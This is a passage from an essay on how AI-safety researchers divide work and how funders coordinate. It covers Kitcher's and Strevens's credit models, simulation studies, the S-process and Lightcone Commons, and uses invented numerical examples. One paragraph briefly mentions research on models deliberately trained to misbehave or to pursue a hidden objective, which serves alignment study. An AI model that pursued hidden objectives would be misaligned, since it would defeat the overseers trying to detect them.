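| 20 / 0 | 58.9 | 0 | 58.9 |
| 15 / 5 | 57.0 | 19.0 | 76.0 |
| 12 / 8 | 54.6 | 23.9 | 78.5 |

If all 20 people join the approach that is more likely to succeed, the last five raise its chance of success by only 1.9 percentage points, whereas they would raise the second approach's chance by 19 points. The best split is 12 people on the first approach and 8 on the second.

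Kitcher gives a formula for the best number of researchers on the first approach, (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k. Here N is the total number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the two approaches' chances of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly an approach responds to extra people. If k = 0.2 and the first approach is twice as likely to work, the formula gives 11.7 for a group of 20. Under the same assumptions, splitting up is worthwhile once there are five researchers. With 100 researchers, the best split is 52/48, because about 50 people are enough to bring either approach nearly to its maximum chance of success.

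### What credit-seekers do

Now suppose that the researchers care only about winning a prize for solving the problem, and that everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of winning it. When all 20 are on the first approach, each has a 58.9%/20 = 2.9% chance of the prize. Someone who moved to the second approach and worked on it alone would have a 5.4% chance, so researchers move until the split is 15/5. At that point, people on either approach have about a 3.8% chance, and nobody can do better by moving.

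The community then has a 76% chance of success. Selfish researchers have recovered 87% of what it lost when everyone joined the favourite.

The researchers stop short of a 12/8 split because they compare average returns, while the community needs equal marginal returns. If one of the 15 moved to the second approach, the first approach's chance of success would fall by 0.7 percentage points and the second's would rise by 2.0. But that person's own chance of the prize would fall from 3.8% to 3.5%, because they would be sharing the second approach's smaller chance of success with five others. The researchers are correctly working out their own expected pay, although a funder who compared averages would be making a mistake.

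Kitcher shows that when both approaches have plenty of people, researchers seeking credit divide roughly in proportion to p₁ and p₂. A hundred researchers would split 67/33 instead of the ideal 52/48. This lowers the community's chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point, since both approaches are already close to their limits. The loss is larger when researchers are scarce.

Self-interest works less well if an approach needs a critical mass. Suppose an approach's chance of success rises slowly with the first few researchers, then faster, and reaches its maximum with six. The 20 researchers have at best a 90% chance of success, with at least six on each approach. If they all start on the first, each has a 3.0% chance of the prize. Under the S-shaped curve that Kitcher uses, one person on the second approach would have only a 2.2% chance, so nobody moves and the community's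 chance of success stays at 60%. Two people who moved together would have 3.9% each, and others would then gain by following them until the community's chance reached 90%. Kitcher's remedy is some local autocracy, in which a laboratory director who changes direction takes the graduate students along.

He also extends the argument from methods to theories. A community that puts everyone on the theory with a 51% chance of being true gains a lot if that theory is right and wastes all its work if it is wrong. If the gain and the loss are the same size, the expected gain is only 2% of that amount. Keeping people on both theories is therefore better unless a true theory would probably fail to overcome its problems even with enough people, or unless an early commitment is worth far more than a later answer.

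### Rewarding only the first discoverer

*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) describes how science gives credit. Scientists are rewarded for what they achieve, not for effort or talent, and only the first discovery of something counts as an achievement, so a laboratory that finishes a week late gets no credit. Strevens argues that this rule helps society by improving how scientists choose between research programmes.

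He compares the priority rule with a scheme he calls Marge, which pays researchers according to how much they raise their own project's chance of success. In the example above, Marge would lead to the best split, 12/8, because each person's reward would match what they add for the community. This result assumes that at most one approach can work. If both could succeed independently, the best split would be 13/7, because some of the second approach's successes would be redundant.

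Marge would still reward the redundant successes, so the researchers would stay at 12/8. The priority rule doesn't reward them, which makes the approach more likely to finish second less attractive and moves researchers towards the stronger one. Strevens therefore thinks the rule suits science especially well, since successes after the first usually bring little extra benefit there.

The priority rule can also draw too many people to the favourite approach. When Kitcher's prize goes to one person, with equal chances for everyone on the successful approach, 15 people choose the favourite when 12 or 13 would be best. Whether the priority rule improves the division of labour therefore depends partly on how the people on a successful project share the credit.

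### What scientists know about one another

To respond correctly to these incentives, researchers need to know how many people are working on each project and how its chance of success grows with extra people. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, doubt that researchers usually know either, and use simulations to see what happens when they don't.

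In their first test, Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects. Both projects had the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, but the harder one needed more people to reach that maximum. The scientists were scattered over a grid of 35 by 35 units, where distance represented how readily people communicate. Each scientist could see the choices of others within a certain radius, and joined whichever project they seemed to help most. When the scientists could see everyone's choices, the simulation reproduced the results of Kitcher and Strevens. When the radius was 12 units or less, each scientist could see at most about 37% of the others, and a majority chose the easier project, which was a severe misallocation. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one.

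This happens because the scientists count only the colleagues they can see, so the easier project seems less crowded than it is. The same can happen to the 20 researchers. Suppose they all work on the first approach, but each knows about only eight of the others. Each then thinks nine people are sharing the prize, which would give them a 5.6% chance if they stay, compared with 5.4% if they move to the second approach alone. Nobody moves, and the community's chance remains 58.9%.

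In Muldoon and Weisberg's second test, the scientists disagreed about how easy the projects were but were right on average. Between 1% and 7% of them chose the wrong project, depending on how much they disagreed. This rose to almost 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. With 500 scientists, the easier project always attracted too many, but with 50, about 17% wrongly chose the harder one. When Muldoon and Weisberg combined the two kinds of ignorance, the errors partly cancelled at short ranges of vision, because some scientists who couldn't see how crowded the easier project was also underestimated the difficulty of the other.

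Muldoon and Weisberg also question what a probability such as 0.6 means. Phlogiston chemistry never had any chance of explaining how substances react, however promising it looked. They conclude that a probability between 0 and 1 can only describe people's opinion of a project, and they see no reason why a whole community should share the same opinion.

Kitcher anticipated the objection that scientists don't know the probabilities. He replied that they have a rough sense of which methods have too many or too few people, and that his model only puts exact numbers on this. But Muldoon and Weisberg point out that this sense can be biased, because scientists mostly talk to colleagues with similar interests, which makes their own topic look more popular than it is. Even scientists with a fair sample would need to know the size of the field to turn proportions into headcounts. The priority rule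 could then make matters worse by adding another push towards a project that already has too many people.

Strevens himself later examined such failures in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), which uses "herding" for an outcome in which one research programme has far more people than it should. Crowding normally discourages people from joining a programme, since each newcomer lowers everyone's expected credit. But if scientists favour one kind of research for reasons unrelated to its merits, crowding only reduces the excess. Suppose the 20 researchers put the two approaches' chances of success with unlimited staff at 0.7 and 0.2, when they are really 0.6 and 0.3. Then 19 choose the first approach and one chooses the second, instead of 15 and 5, and the true chance of success falls from 76% to 64%.

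### Who actually gets the credit

The brake also depends on how little the losers of a race receive. Stein's (2021) doctoral thesis studied races in structural biology, where a public database of protein structures lets researchers identify teams working on the same thing. Losing teams were 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to publish in a top-ten journal. They received 20% fewer citations, and losing had modest effects on their academic careers.

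That is gentler on the losers than a prize only one person can win, but it gives people less reason to avoid a crowded topic. Suppose that whenever an approach succeeds, everyone working on it eventually publishes, and each loser gets 5% as much credit as the winner. In the 20-researcher example, this is enough to keep everyone on the favourite, because it is more likely to succeed and so to earn its 19 losers some credit. If losers get 80% of the winner's credit, the incentive to stay is much stronger. The protein races are only a partial guide, because the losing teams had nearly finished, whereas many people who join a popular research agenda never get that far.

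In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider object that individual scientists, not a committee acting for science, give out credit. Each scientist credits whoever they hear of first, and the person most of them have heard of gets the prestige. In 1935, Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that quantum mechanics couldn't rest on hidden variables, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, when physicists were ready to hear about it, and he got the credit.

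Rubin and Schneider built a model in which news of discoveries spreads through scientists' social networks. They found that well-connected people can accumulate prestige at the expense of marginalised groups even when everyone is equally skilled and no one is prejudiced. They argue that this can also make the division of labour worse. A researcher who expects a better-known rival to get the credit has less reason to enter a race, even one the researcher is best suited to win.

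### Searching an unknown landscape

The researchers in Kitcher's model choose from a short list of approaches, but people often don't know what the options are until somebody tries them. Weisberg and Muldoon built a simulation of this situation in 2009. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes it as a grid where each point is a way of studying a topic and the height at that point is the approach's scientific significance. Most of the ground is flat, with two hills that nobody can see from a distance.

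The simulated scientists come in three types. Controls look for better approaches and ignore what everyone else has done. Followers look among approaches similar to their own for better ones that others have already tried. Mavericks also use what others have found, but they prefer approaches nobody has tried. Weisberg and Muldoon found that communities of followers did worse than communities of controls, while communities of mavericks did far better than both. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive.

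This would be an argument for rewarding people who try something new, but in 2015 Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson argued that Weisberg and Muldoon had made errors, and that avoiding old ground need not be the best strategy. They introduced "swarm" scientists, who adopt approaches similar but not identical to their neighbours' successful ones. In the same year, Johanna Thoma objected that the original results suggested everyone should be a maverick, so they didn't support a division of labour. She blamed implausible modelling choices. In her own model, some scientists look for approaches very different from everyone else's, others work close to what is known, and a mixture of the two can do best.

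In Samuli Pöyhönen's version of the model, a patch of ground loses value as people explore it. He found that a variety of research styles helps only when the problem is hard enough. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language, but also showed that small changes to the rules the simulated scientists follow can affect the results a lot.

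Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski, in *Argumentative Landscapes*, suggest treating such models as contributions to an argument and judging them as a family. Judged this way, they give some support to the idea that a community benefits from having a few people who try unusual things, but no reliable figure for how many. In the original simulation, trying something new also has no more drawbacks than following a known path, which is rarely true in a career.

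### Why scientists crowd into big problems

Researchers also choose between a famous problem and their ordinary work. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models this choice as whether to enter a race. The first scientist to solve the problem wins a prize V. Entrants pay a fixed cost F to learn the methods and equip a laboratory, and they give up their usual work until somebody solves the problem.

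Each scientist has some "scientific capital", which covers ability, money, staff and contacts. An entrant with capital h wins with probability h/H, where H is the total capital of everyone in the race. The expected time to a solution is d/H, where d is the problem's difficulty. If each unit of capital would otherwise earn x per unit of time, the entrant's expected payoff is (h/H) × (V − xd) − F.

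In one of Bergstrom and colleagues' examples, three linguists with capital of 10, 5 and 4 could try to decode some ancient symbols. The prize is 20, the difficulty is 5, x is 1 and the fixed cost is 4. If the first two enter, their expected payoffs are 6 and 1. The third would lose 0.84 on average by joining them, and so stays out. The first and third could also enter and keep the second out, but Bergstrom and colleagues consider this less likely because the third has less to gain than the second from entering and more to lose if all three enter. They expect the scientists with the most capital to take up the big problem while everyone else carries on as before.

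This doesn't guarantee that the right number of people enter. Suppose there are many identical researchers, each with capital of 1, and F is also 1, while the other numbers are unchanged. Then 15 of them enter, because (20 − 5)/15 = 1 just covers the fixed cost. Society also bears the fixed costs, but it wants an early solution. If each month without one costs society 45, the best number of researchers is 15. If a month costs 5, the best number is 5, and the other ten have wasted their preparation. If a month costs 100, the best number is 22.

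Now suppose the problem becomes twice as important, so each month of delay costs society 90 instead of 45, and the prize doubles to 40. The number of entrants rises from 15 to 35, but the best number rises only to 21, because each extra person adds less speed than the one before. With these numbers, prizes that grow in proportion to a problem's importance attract too many people to the most important problems and leave too few for the rest. The result could differ if researchers learned from one another during the race, or if the prize grew more slowly than the problem's importance.

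Publishing partial results changes who takes part. Bergstrom and colleagues describe two microbiologists, with capital of 10 and 6, who want to know how a bacterium spread from songbirds to ducks and geese. They must first find the relevant mutations and then work out how they act. Both stages have a difficulty of 15, but the prize is 60 for the first and 30 for the second. If starting the second stage costs 5, both researchers do both stages and publish each result immediately. If it costs 6, the weaker one drops out after the first stage, and the expected time to complete the second rises from 0.94 to 1.5 units.

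If the journals had accepted only a complete solution, the weaker researcher might have stayed for both stages. Open publication can therefore delay a problem's solution, although it lets everyone build on each result as soon as it appears. In the model, people are more likely to publish a stage at once when it is valuable or easy, when their competitors are strong and when they have little capital.

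### Easy publication and salaries

Topics that produce a steady supply of papers have another advantage for researchers, who may lose their funding before a longer project is finished. Suppose two research agendas would each earn a researcher 5 units of credit over five years, but one yields a unit every year and the other yields all 5 at the end. If the researcher has a 20% chance each year of losing funding before publishing, the first agenda is worth 2.7 units on average and the second 1.6. The community may value both agendas equally, because somebody else can finish the work, but a researcher who has to leave still loses the credit.

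Braun's complaint that jobs and funding in AI safety reward less ambitious research fits this pattern, but it is one researcher's impression. Ambitious work can also be unpopular because people have good reason to think it will fail.

Researchers can each expect less credit as more people join a topic, but an employer usually pays the twentieth person about as much as the tenth. In the 20-researcher example, if jobs on the first approach pay more and researchers value the difference at about two thirds of the credit they could expect at 15/5, all 20 stay on the first approach. A bonus for the second approach worth about a third of that credit would instead move them from 15/5 to the best split of 12/8.

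AI companies can tell their researchers what to work on, which removes one of Kitcher's problems. A company that employed all 20 researchers would move people between approaches until the last person on each added the same amount, rather than compare average shares of credit. If it wanted what society wants, it would choose the 12/8 split.

However, companies may value the approaches differently. Suppose success with the first approach would also improve a company's products, making it worth ten times as much to the company as success with the second. The company would then choose 17/3, which gives a 71.5% chance of solving the problem, still much better than putting everyone on the favourite. But if success with the second approach were worth nothing to the company, it would assign nobody to it, and the chance would fall to 58.9%.

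In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for such gaps. They counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published on each approach between January 2022 and July 2024. Because companies keep some of their research secret, they also considered how much incentive companies had to pursue each approach. Three approaches had few or no papers and seemed unlikely to become much more attractive to companies. These were multi-agent safety, which studies what can go wrong when many AI systems interact; safety by design, which tries to build systems that are safe from the start; and model organisms of misalignment, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them.

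Part of the count quickly went out of date. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, so that other teams could practise finding it. The companies had seemed unlikely to pursue this kind of model organism. A researcher who had joined that area because of the 2024 list might soon have found far more people working in it than expected.

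## Several funders giving to one field

Researchers who want credit tend to crowd onto the most promising approach, but funders with overlapping aims often hold back because each would like someone else to pay for the project they both value. The grantmaking platform Lightcone Commons contrasts this with business investment, where everyone wants to be first because early investors get the most equity per dollar. Philanthropists all want to give last, because they have more money left for their own favourites if others have already paid for the shared projects.

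### The waiting game

Suppose Clara and Dan each have $1 million left to give. Both want a new interpretability laboratory to open. It costs $1 million, can't use more than that, and is worth 10 units to each of them (these numbers are also invented). Each also has another project they could fund, worth 6 units per million dollars to them and nothing to the other. They must decide at the same time. Each cell of the table lists Clara's result first.

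| | Dan pays | Dan waits |
|---|---|---|
| Clara pays | 10 / 10 | 10 / 16 |
| Clara waits | 16 / 10 | 6 / 6 |

Clara should wait and spend her million on her favourite if she expects Dan to pay, and pay if she expects him to wait. Dan faces the same choice, so each needs to know what the other will do. If they don't know and reason alike, the only plan that neither would want to change is for each to pay with probability 0.4. There is then a 36% chance that neither pays and a 16% chance that both do, which wastes a million dollars. Each gets 10 units on average, the same as from paying the whole bill alone. If they split the bill, each would get 10 + 3 = 13.

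If each funder's private favourite is worth 12 units instead of 6, each will wait regardless of what it expects the other to do, and the laboratory will never open. Both would still do better by splitting the bill, which would give each of them 10 + 6 = 16 units instead of 12.

Funders usually have some time to see what others do, but this doesn't remove the problem. If favourites are again worth 6 units, and each month of delay takes half a unit off the laboratory's value to each funder, then after eight months paying for it alone is no better than funding a private favourite. Before then, Clara loses half a unit by waiting another month, but gains 6 if Dan pays for the laboratory. Waiting and paying are equally good for her if Dan has about a 1 in 12 chance of paying each month. If both funders have that chance, there is about a one in four chance that neither pays within the eight months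 and the laboratory gets nothing.

Funders who expect to meet again have a reason to share costs. Suppose Clara and Dan split a bill like this every year, and one year Clara leaves Dan to pay it all. She gains 3 units that year, but if Dan stops cooperating, she loses 3 in every later year. So she can't expect to gain overall if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. Donors who plan to give everything away within a year or two, perhaps because they expect advanced AI soon, have less reason to cooperate.

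### Crowding out and double counting

Now suppose Coefficient Giving would pay for the whole laboratory if nobody else did. If a donor gives the laboratory $100,000, Coefficient reduces its grant to $900,000 and the laboratory's budget stays the same. The donor has in effect given $100,000 to whatever Coefficient funds next. If that next project achieves 4 units per million dollars, the gift achieves 0.4 units instead of the 1 unit that the donor may claim.

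In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach (2026), a recent evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, complains that the fund's evaluators pay too little attention to this. He says that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, is often happy for more flexible funders to skip the organisations it fully funds and back good projects that it won't fund. Those funders need to know which good projects Good Ventures won't fund. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders* suggests that Coefficient publish the grants its staff think are good but Moskovitz doesn't want to make.

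Crowding out makes a gift look more effective than it was. Funders can also overstate their combined impact even when each one's claim is correct. Suppose a laboratory would lower AI risk by 10 units but can't open without a million dollars, and Clara and Dan each pay half. If neither would have covered for the other, each has a counterfactual impact of 10 units, because the laboratory needed both halves to open. Together they can claim 20 units, although the laboratory lowered risk by only 10, and a founder whom nobody could have replaced can claim the same 10 again. If each would have covered for the other, each one's counterfactual impact is only the good that the other did elsewhere with the half million dollars saved.

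This can lead to bad decisions as well as inflated reports. Suppose three funders with the same aims each put $1 million into a project that needs all $3 million and achieves 12 units. Elsewhere, each million would achieve 5 units. Each funder correctly reasons that if it left by itself, 12 units would be lost and 5 gained, so all three stay. If all three left, they would achieve 15 units in total.

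Suppose a project achieves 12 units if three funders each give a million and nothing if any of them doesn't, while each million could achieve 5 units elsewhere. The Shapley value divides credit by averaging what each funder adds over every order in which the three could have joined. It gives each funder 4 units, which is less than 5, so funders who relied on it would give elsewhere. That is the right choice if they decide together, because their money would achieve 15 units elsewhere. But if two of them have already spent their money on the project, the third should ignore her share of 4 and fund it too, because her million now adds 12 units.

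Matching schemes encourage double counting. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes matching pledges as promises to add, for example, $0.50, $1 or $3 for every dollar that outside donors give, up to a limit. If a donor gives $100,000 and the fund matches it one to one, each may claim credit for the full $200,000. Applicants who accepted such pledges also got a boost in the fund's evaluations, because its algorithm counted the outside money. If those donors would have given anyway, the boost rewards applicants for money that the pledge did not attract.

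### What the money would otherwise have done

Rowe (2025), in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, applies similar reasoning to people who influence other people's giving, such as donor advisers and research organisations. Donors who want to do the most good should look for the most cost-effective project, but an adviser's impact is the difference between what a donor funds and what the donor would otherwise have funded.

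Suppose an adviser has time to persuade one of two donors, each with $1 million. The first would move from safety research worth 95 units to research worth 100. The second, a local foundation, would move from a project worth 1 unit to an AI policy course worth 10. Persuading the first donor adds 5 units and persuading the second adds 9, although the course is only a tenth as good as the research. Rowe also says there are probably far more projects at the 10-unit level than at the 100-unit level, so a donor starting at 1 unit has more ways to improve.

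The size of the gift and the chance of success can each reverse the answer. If the first donor had $2 million, the adviser would add 10 units by persuading that donor, compared with 9 by persuading the foundation. With equal gifts, the adviser should prefer the first donor if the foundation is less than 56% as likely to agree as that donor.

Projects also need people, who may be scarcer than money in AI safety. Suppose the policy course hires two researchers who would each have added 3 units at a stronger organisation, while the first donor's move leaves staffing unchanged. The foundation's money then adds 9 − 6 = 3 units, less than the first donor's 5. Rowe's comparison still works, but the adviser has to ask what both the donor and the staff would otherwise have done.

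It is also hard to check what a donor would otherwise have funded, and charities have an interest in believing that it was worthless. A mediocre organisation can excuse almost any result by saying that its donors would have wasted the money. Rowe's example is a programme funded by a New York City community foundation with no ties to effective altruism, and he discloses complicated conflicts of interest there. An outsider would want to see the foundation's previous grants before accepting the excuse.

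The same argument can count against a charity. Chang pointed out that anyone who funds a new charity deserves little credit for the donors it later attracts if those donors would otherwise have given to equally good projects, and may deserve negative credit if the other projects were better. An AI safety group that wins $1 million from Coefficient may therefore have reduced the good that Coefficient does, even though the group will report the grant as a success. The grant is a gain only if Coefficient would otherwise have spent the money on something worse.

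### The S-process

Clara and Dan could avoid most of these problems by agreeing on a rule for sharing costs. The S-process provides one. Each evaluator reads applications and draws a curve for each applicant showing the marginal return at every level of funding. Software turns the curves into a simulated set of grants. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the evaluators discuss their disagreements, vote on which topics to take up first, and revise their curves until the end of the last meeting.

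Funders then draw similar curves for the evaluators. For example, a funder might follow one evaluator for the first $2 million and split any further money between two evaluators. Finally, the funders take turns giving to whichever remaining option has the highest value on their chosen curves, counting everything applicants have already received.

Suppose Clara and Dan follow different evaluators, and each has $300,000 to give in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much each funder values the first, second and third $100,000 that each applicant receives, whoever gives it.

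| Applicant | Clara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10 / 7 / 3 | 2 / 1 / 0 |
| Interpretability laboratory | 8 / 5 / 0 | 9 / 6 / 4 |
| Policy institute | 2 / 1 / 0 | 8 / 5 / 3 |

Clara goes first and gives $100,000 to theory, a grant she values at 10. Dan gives the same amount to the laboratory (9). A second grant to the laboratory is worth only 5 to Clara, so she gives to theory again (7). Dan then gives to policy (8), and Clara gives to the laboratory (5). Dan values a second grant to policy at 5 and a third to the laboratory at 4, so he chooses policy. Each applicant gets $200,000, and Clara and Dan have shared the laboratory's costs without negotiating.

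| What the funders do | Theory / laboratory / policy, $ thousand | Value to Clara | Value to Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the S-process | 200 / 200 / 200 | 33 | 31 |
| Each give as if alone | 200 / 300 / 100 | 32 | 30 |
| Each leave the laboratory to the other | 300 / 0 / 300 | 23 | 19 |

Here the procedure does only slightly better than giving independently, but much better than waiting. Unlike averaging, it doesn't reward people for exaggerating all their numbers, because if Dan multiplied all his values by a thousand, his ranking and therefore his grants would stay the same.

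Equal turns would be unfair if one funder were much richer. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a version in which funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one has $10 million and the other $5 million, they pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a $300,000 project. If one wants to give a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the funder with the higher limit pays the rest.

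### How a funder could game it

Clara can do better by hiding how much she values the laboratory. If she states her value for its second $100,000 as 2 instead of 5, she will spend her last turn on theory, and Dan will pay for the laboratory instead of making his second grant to policy. By her true values, Clara gets 35 units instead of 33, while Dan gets 26 instead of 31. If both pretended that the laboratory was worthless, it would get nothing, and Clara would get 23 units and Dan 19.

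Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (July 2026) that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. His claim is convincing if a funder suddenly rates an old favourite at zero. But Clara had to change only one number, and nobody can prove that she doesn't believe the new one. Dan is protected because Clara needs to predict his choices, which is easy with three applicants and hard with hundreds. A platform that lets funders simulate the result makes this easier.

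Under the proportional rule, a funder can also gain by declaring a smaller budget. Suppose the funder with $10 million gives $5 million to projects that only it supports before the round begins. Its share of the cost of the projects both funders support then falls from two thirds to a half. If those projects cost $3 million, it saves $500,000, which the $5 million funder pays instead.

### Too many applications

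The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used the S-process for years to allocate growing sums. The fund recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, above the $10–20 million it had expected, and its main 2026 round was nearly twice as large.

The evaluators' time didn't grow with the money. Zvi reports that the 2026 round still had over 200 applications after the fund removed those without an initial endorsement. The fund expected each evaluator to spend 30 hours, or nine minutes per application. He has consistently spent more, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. He says nobody can keep that many applications in their head and that the process was "clearly breaking down".

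Zvi also mentions Zach's criticism and considers its specific points valid. Zach says the fund asked evaluators to glance at 150–200 applications in one hour, about 20 seconds per application, and score their interest in each. He thinks he read none in full, and other evaluators often used AI summaries. He also complains about software faults and a five-month wait between the application deadline and the decisions.

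Zach's most serious complaint is that some curves didn't express what the evaluators believed. One experienced evaluator's curves initially fell to zero by $1.7 million for every applicant. After Zach objected, the evaluator changed them to show that some applicants could use more. A commenter who thought he might be that evaluator said the figure made more sense in context but endorsed the criticism. The S-process can only be as good as these curves, and few people have practice drawing them.

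Ethan, who runs the organisation behind the fund, replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications and could divide the work among themselves. Fifty applications in 30 hours still leaves only 36 minutes for each, less any time spent in meetings. He also said that speculation grants, a faster option that selected people can approve between rounds, had provided over $8 million in April and May.

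Even so, Zach guessed that the fund's grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget, and Zvi's overall view is positive. Both were participants giving their impressions, and neither compared the grants with those chosen by another method.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who had helped develop the fund's software, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to offer the S-process to more funders. He expected $15–25 million in the first round and planned a new round every three months. Evaluators receive 2% of the money given on their recommendations, and the platform charges another 3%, so a $20 million round costs funders $1 million in fees.

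Evaluators no longer have to look at every application. Zvi plans to leave out most projects outside his main areas of interest. This saves time, but if a theory expert ranks only theory and a policy expert ranks only policy, neither judges how to divide money between the two. The funder makes that decision by choosing how much to give through each evaluator. Habryka suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates, and that those who want to choose projects directly spend about 50 hours.

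The first round's tentative list included $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Moskovitz and about $9 million from six others. Tallinn's money was conditional on $10 million from other funders, so they couldn't just wait for him to pay. The platform had added some new donors, but it still depended on Tallinn and Moskovitz, who were also the two funders of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and accounted for about three fifths of the listed money.

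Funders can withdraw until the round closes, which gives them another chance to leave shared projects for others to fund. If one changes its budget or ranking, the rest may respond, and the round ends only when everyone approves. Habryka said he would broker a compromise or remove a funder if they kept responding to each other without reaching agreement. Anyone who commits money and then fails to send it within two months can never take part again.

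By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and posted a report on them. The platform lets funders and evaluators choose whether to publish the individual grants they funded or recommended. Judging the round would also require knowing what the same people would have funded without the platform, the comparison Rowe asks for.

### Regranting

Even a three-month round is slow for a researcher whose salary runs out next month. In regranting, a funder gives individuals their own budgets and lets them make grants without waiting for a committee. Lightcone Commons runs such a programme alongside its rounds. If a regrantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to that project goes back into the regrantor's budget. With a 70% chance of full repayment, the grant costs the regrantor only $3,000 on average, so the regrantor has much less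 reason to wait for someone else to fund the project.

Regrantors can also use what they already know about people, whereas a central team has to investigate strangers. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some good ideas partly because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth.

Very small budgets work differently. *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* describes how participants with $600 between them sorted projects into yes, no and maybe, then voted on which ones stood out. They supported many projects, partly because an extra signal of support seemed more valuable than an extra $10. The scheme used quadratic matching, which favours projects with many donors. Under the standard formula, ten people who give $10 each count for ten times as much as one person who gives $100.

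Funders who want less delegation can share information or pool their money. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* describes grantmaking.ai, a public database where people can post evaluations of AI safety projects and donors can coordinate. It helps donors find gaps, but a donor who sees a gap can still wait for somebody else to fill it. The Alignment Project, announced in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, is a shared programme backed by a coalition of funders, with £27 million in total funding. Funders who pool their money don't have to settle who pays for each project, but each has less control over which projects are chosen.

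Regrantors and committees also make different mistakes. Suppose ten people independently consider an unusual but excellent project, and each has a 20% chance of recognising its value. If any of them can fund it alone, the project has an 89% chance of being funded. If six must agree, its chance is below 1%. Now suppose a political campaign would do harm, and each person has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good project. The chance that at least one regrantor funds it is 65%, while a committee that needs six votes would almost never fund it.

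The S-process shares some of this risk, since one enthusiastic evaluator with a funder's backing can be enough to get a project funded. In Lightcone Commons, no funder or evaluator can block another funder's grant. Each funder in its regranting programme can choose to review grants personally, have staff go through a checklist, or let the money go out immediately. A funder could reasonably let regrantors support a theorist for six months without review but check anything that involves lobbying.

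## The limits of top-down allocation

If one person had controlled both Clara's and Dan's budgets, neither would have waited for the other to pay for the laboratory. A central allocator can also avoid duplication. Suppose (with invented numbers) that five funders each pick one of ten equally good projects at random, and that a second grant to the same project adds nothing. They would support 4.1 different projects on average, while a single allocator with the same money would support five.

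A central allocator can also get a project past a threshold, as when Kitcher's laboratory director moves a whole group to a new approach at once. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, makes a similar case for its own size in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It argues that universities and small non-profits work too slowly to keep up with AI companies, and that catching up takes a critical mass of researchers and plenty of computing power. Resolution benefits from this argument, but small grants to separate researchers would not buy the same concentration of people and computing power.

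Some useful work is neglected because it suits neither researchers nor companies. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new organisations, points out that aviation has accident investigators and finance has independent auditors, while AI had nothing similar until recently. A researcher who wants credit for discoveries has little reason to spend years setting up an investigation body, and an AI company may not want to pay for one that could embarrass it. A large funder can pay a founder to set one up.

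### Knowledge that nobody can collect

These advantages depend on the allocator knowing what to fund, and the economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that any planner could know enough. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy relies on is dispersed among many people, each of whom knows a few local facts, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo. Much of this knowledge doesn't fit into statistics, and it changes too quickly for a central office to keep up.

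Hayek's next premise is that prices summarise this knowledge, so markets don't need anyone to collect it. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less of it without having to know why. He also assumes that people respond to prices out of self-interest, so that tin goes to the uses where it is worth most.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi applied similar reasoning to science in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagined a group doing a huge jigsaw puzzle. If each person took a share of the pieces home, they would get nowhere. They do best when they work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. Scientists similarly coordinate by reading each other's results, and Polanyi saw the market as a special case of such mutual adjustment. No director could plan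 the work because nobody can foresee what the next piece will reveal. In January 1945, Polanyi and Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio what practical use relativity might have, and neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded that July.

Polanyi accepted that somebody has to hand out grants. He thought this would work well as long as the funders followed scientific opinion about which people and subjects were most promising. No single scientist can judge all of science, but each can judge the subjects close to their own, and these areas overlap.

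Hayek's premise that knowledge is dispersed holds for research at least as well as for trade. A theorist may suspect that a proof is hopeless months before writing anything about it, and may know the one colleague who could fix it. But his premise that prices convey such knowledge fails here, because nobody sells reductions in the probability of an AI catastrophe, so no price rises when a promising agenda runs short of people. Researchers' time and computing power have prices, but these largely reflect what AI companies will pay to build products. A high salary for interpretability researchers might only mean that their work helps companies sell models.

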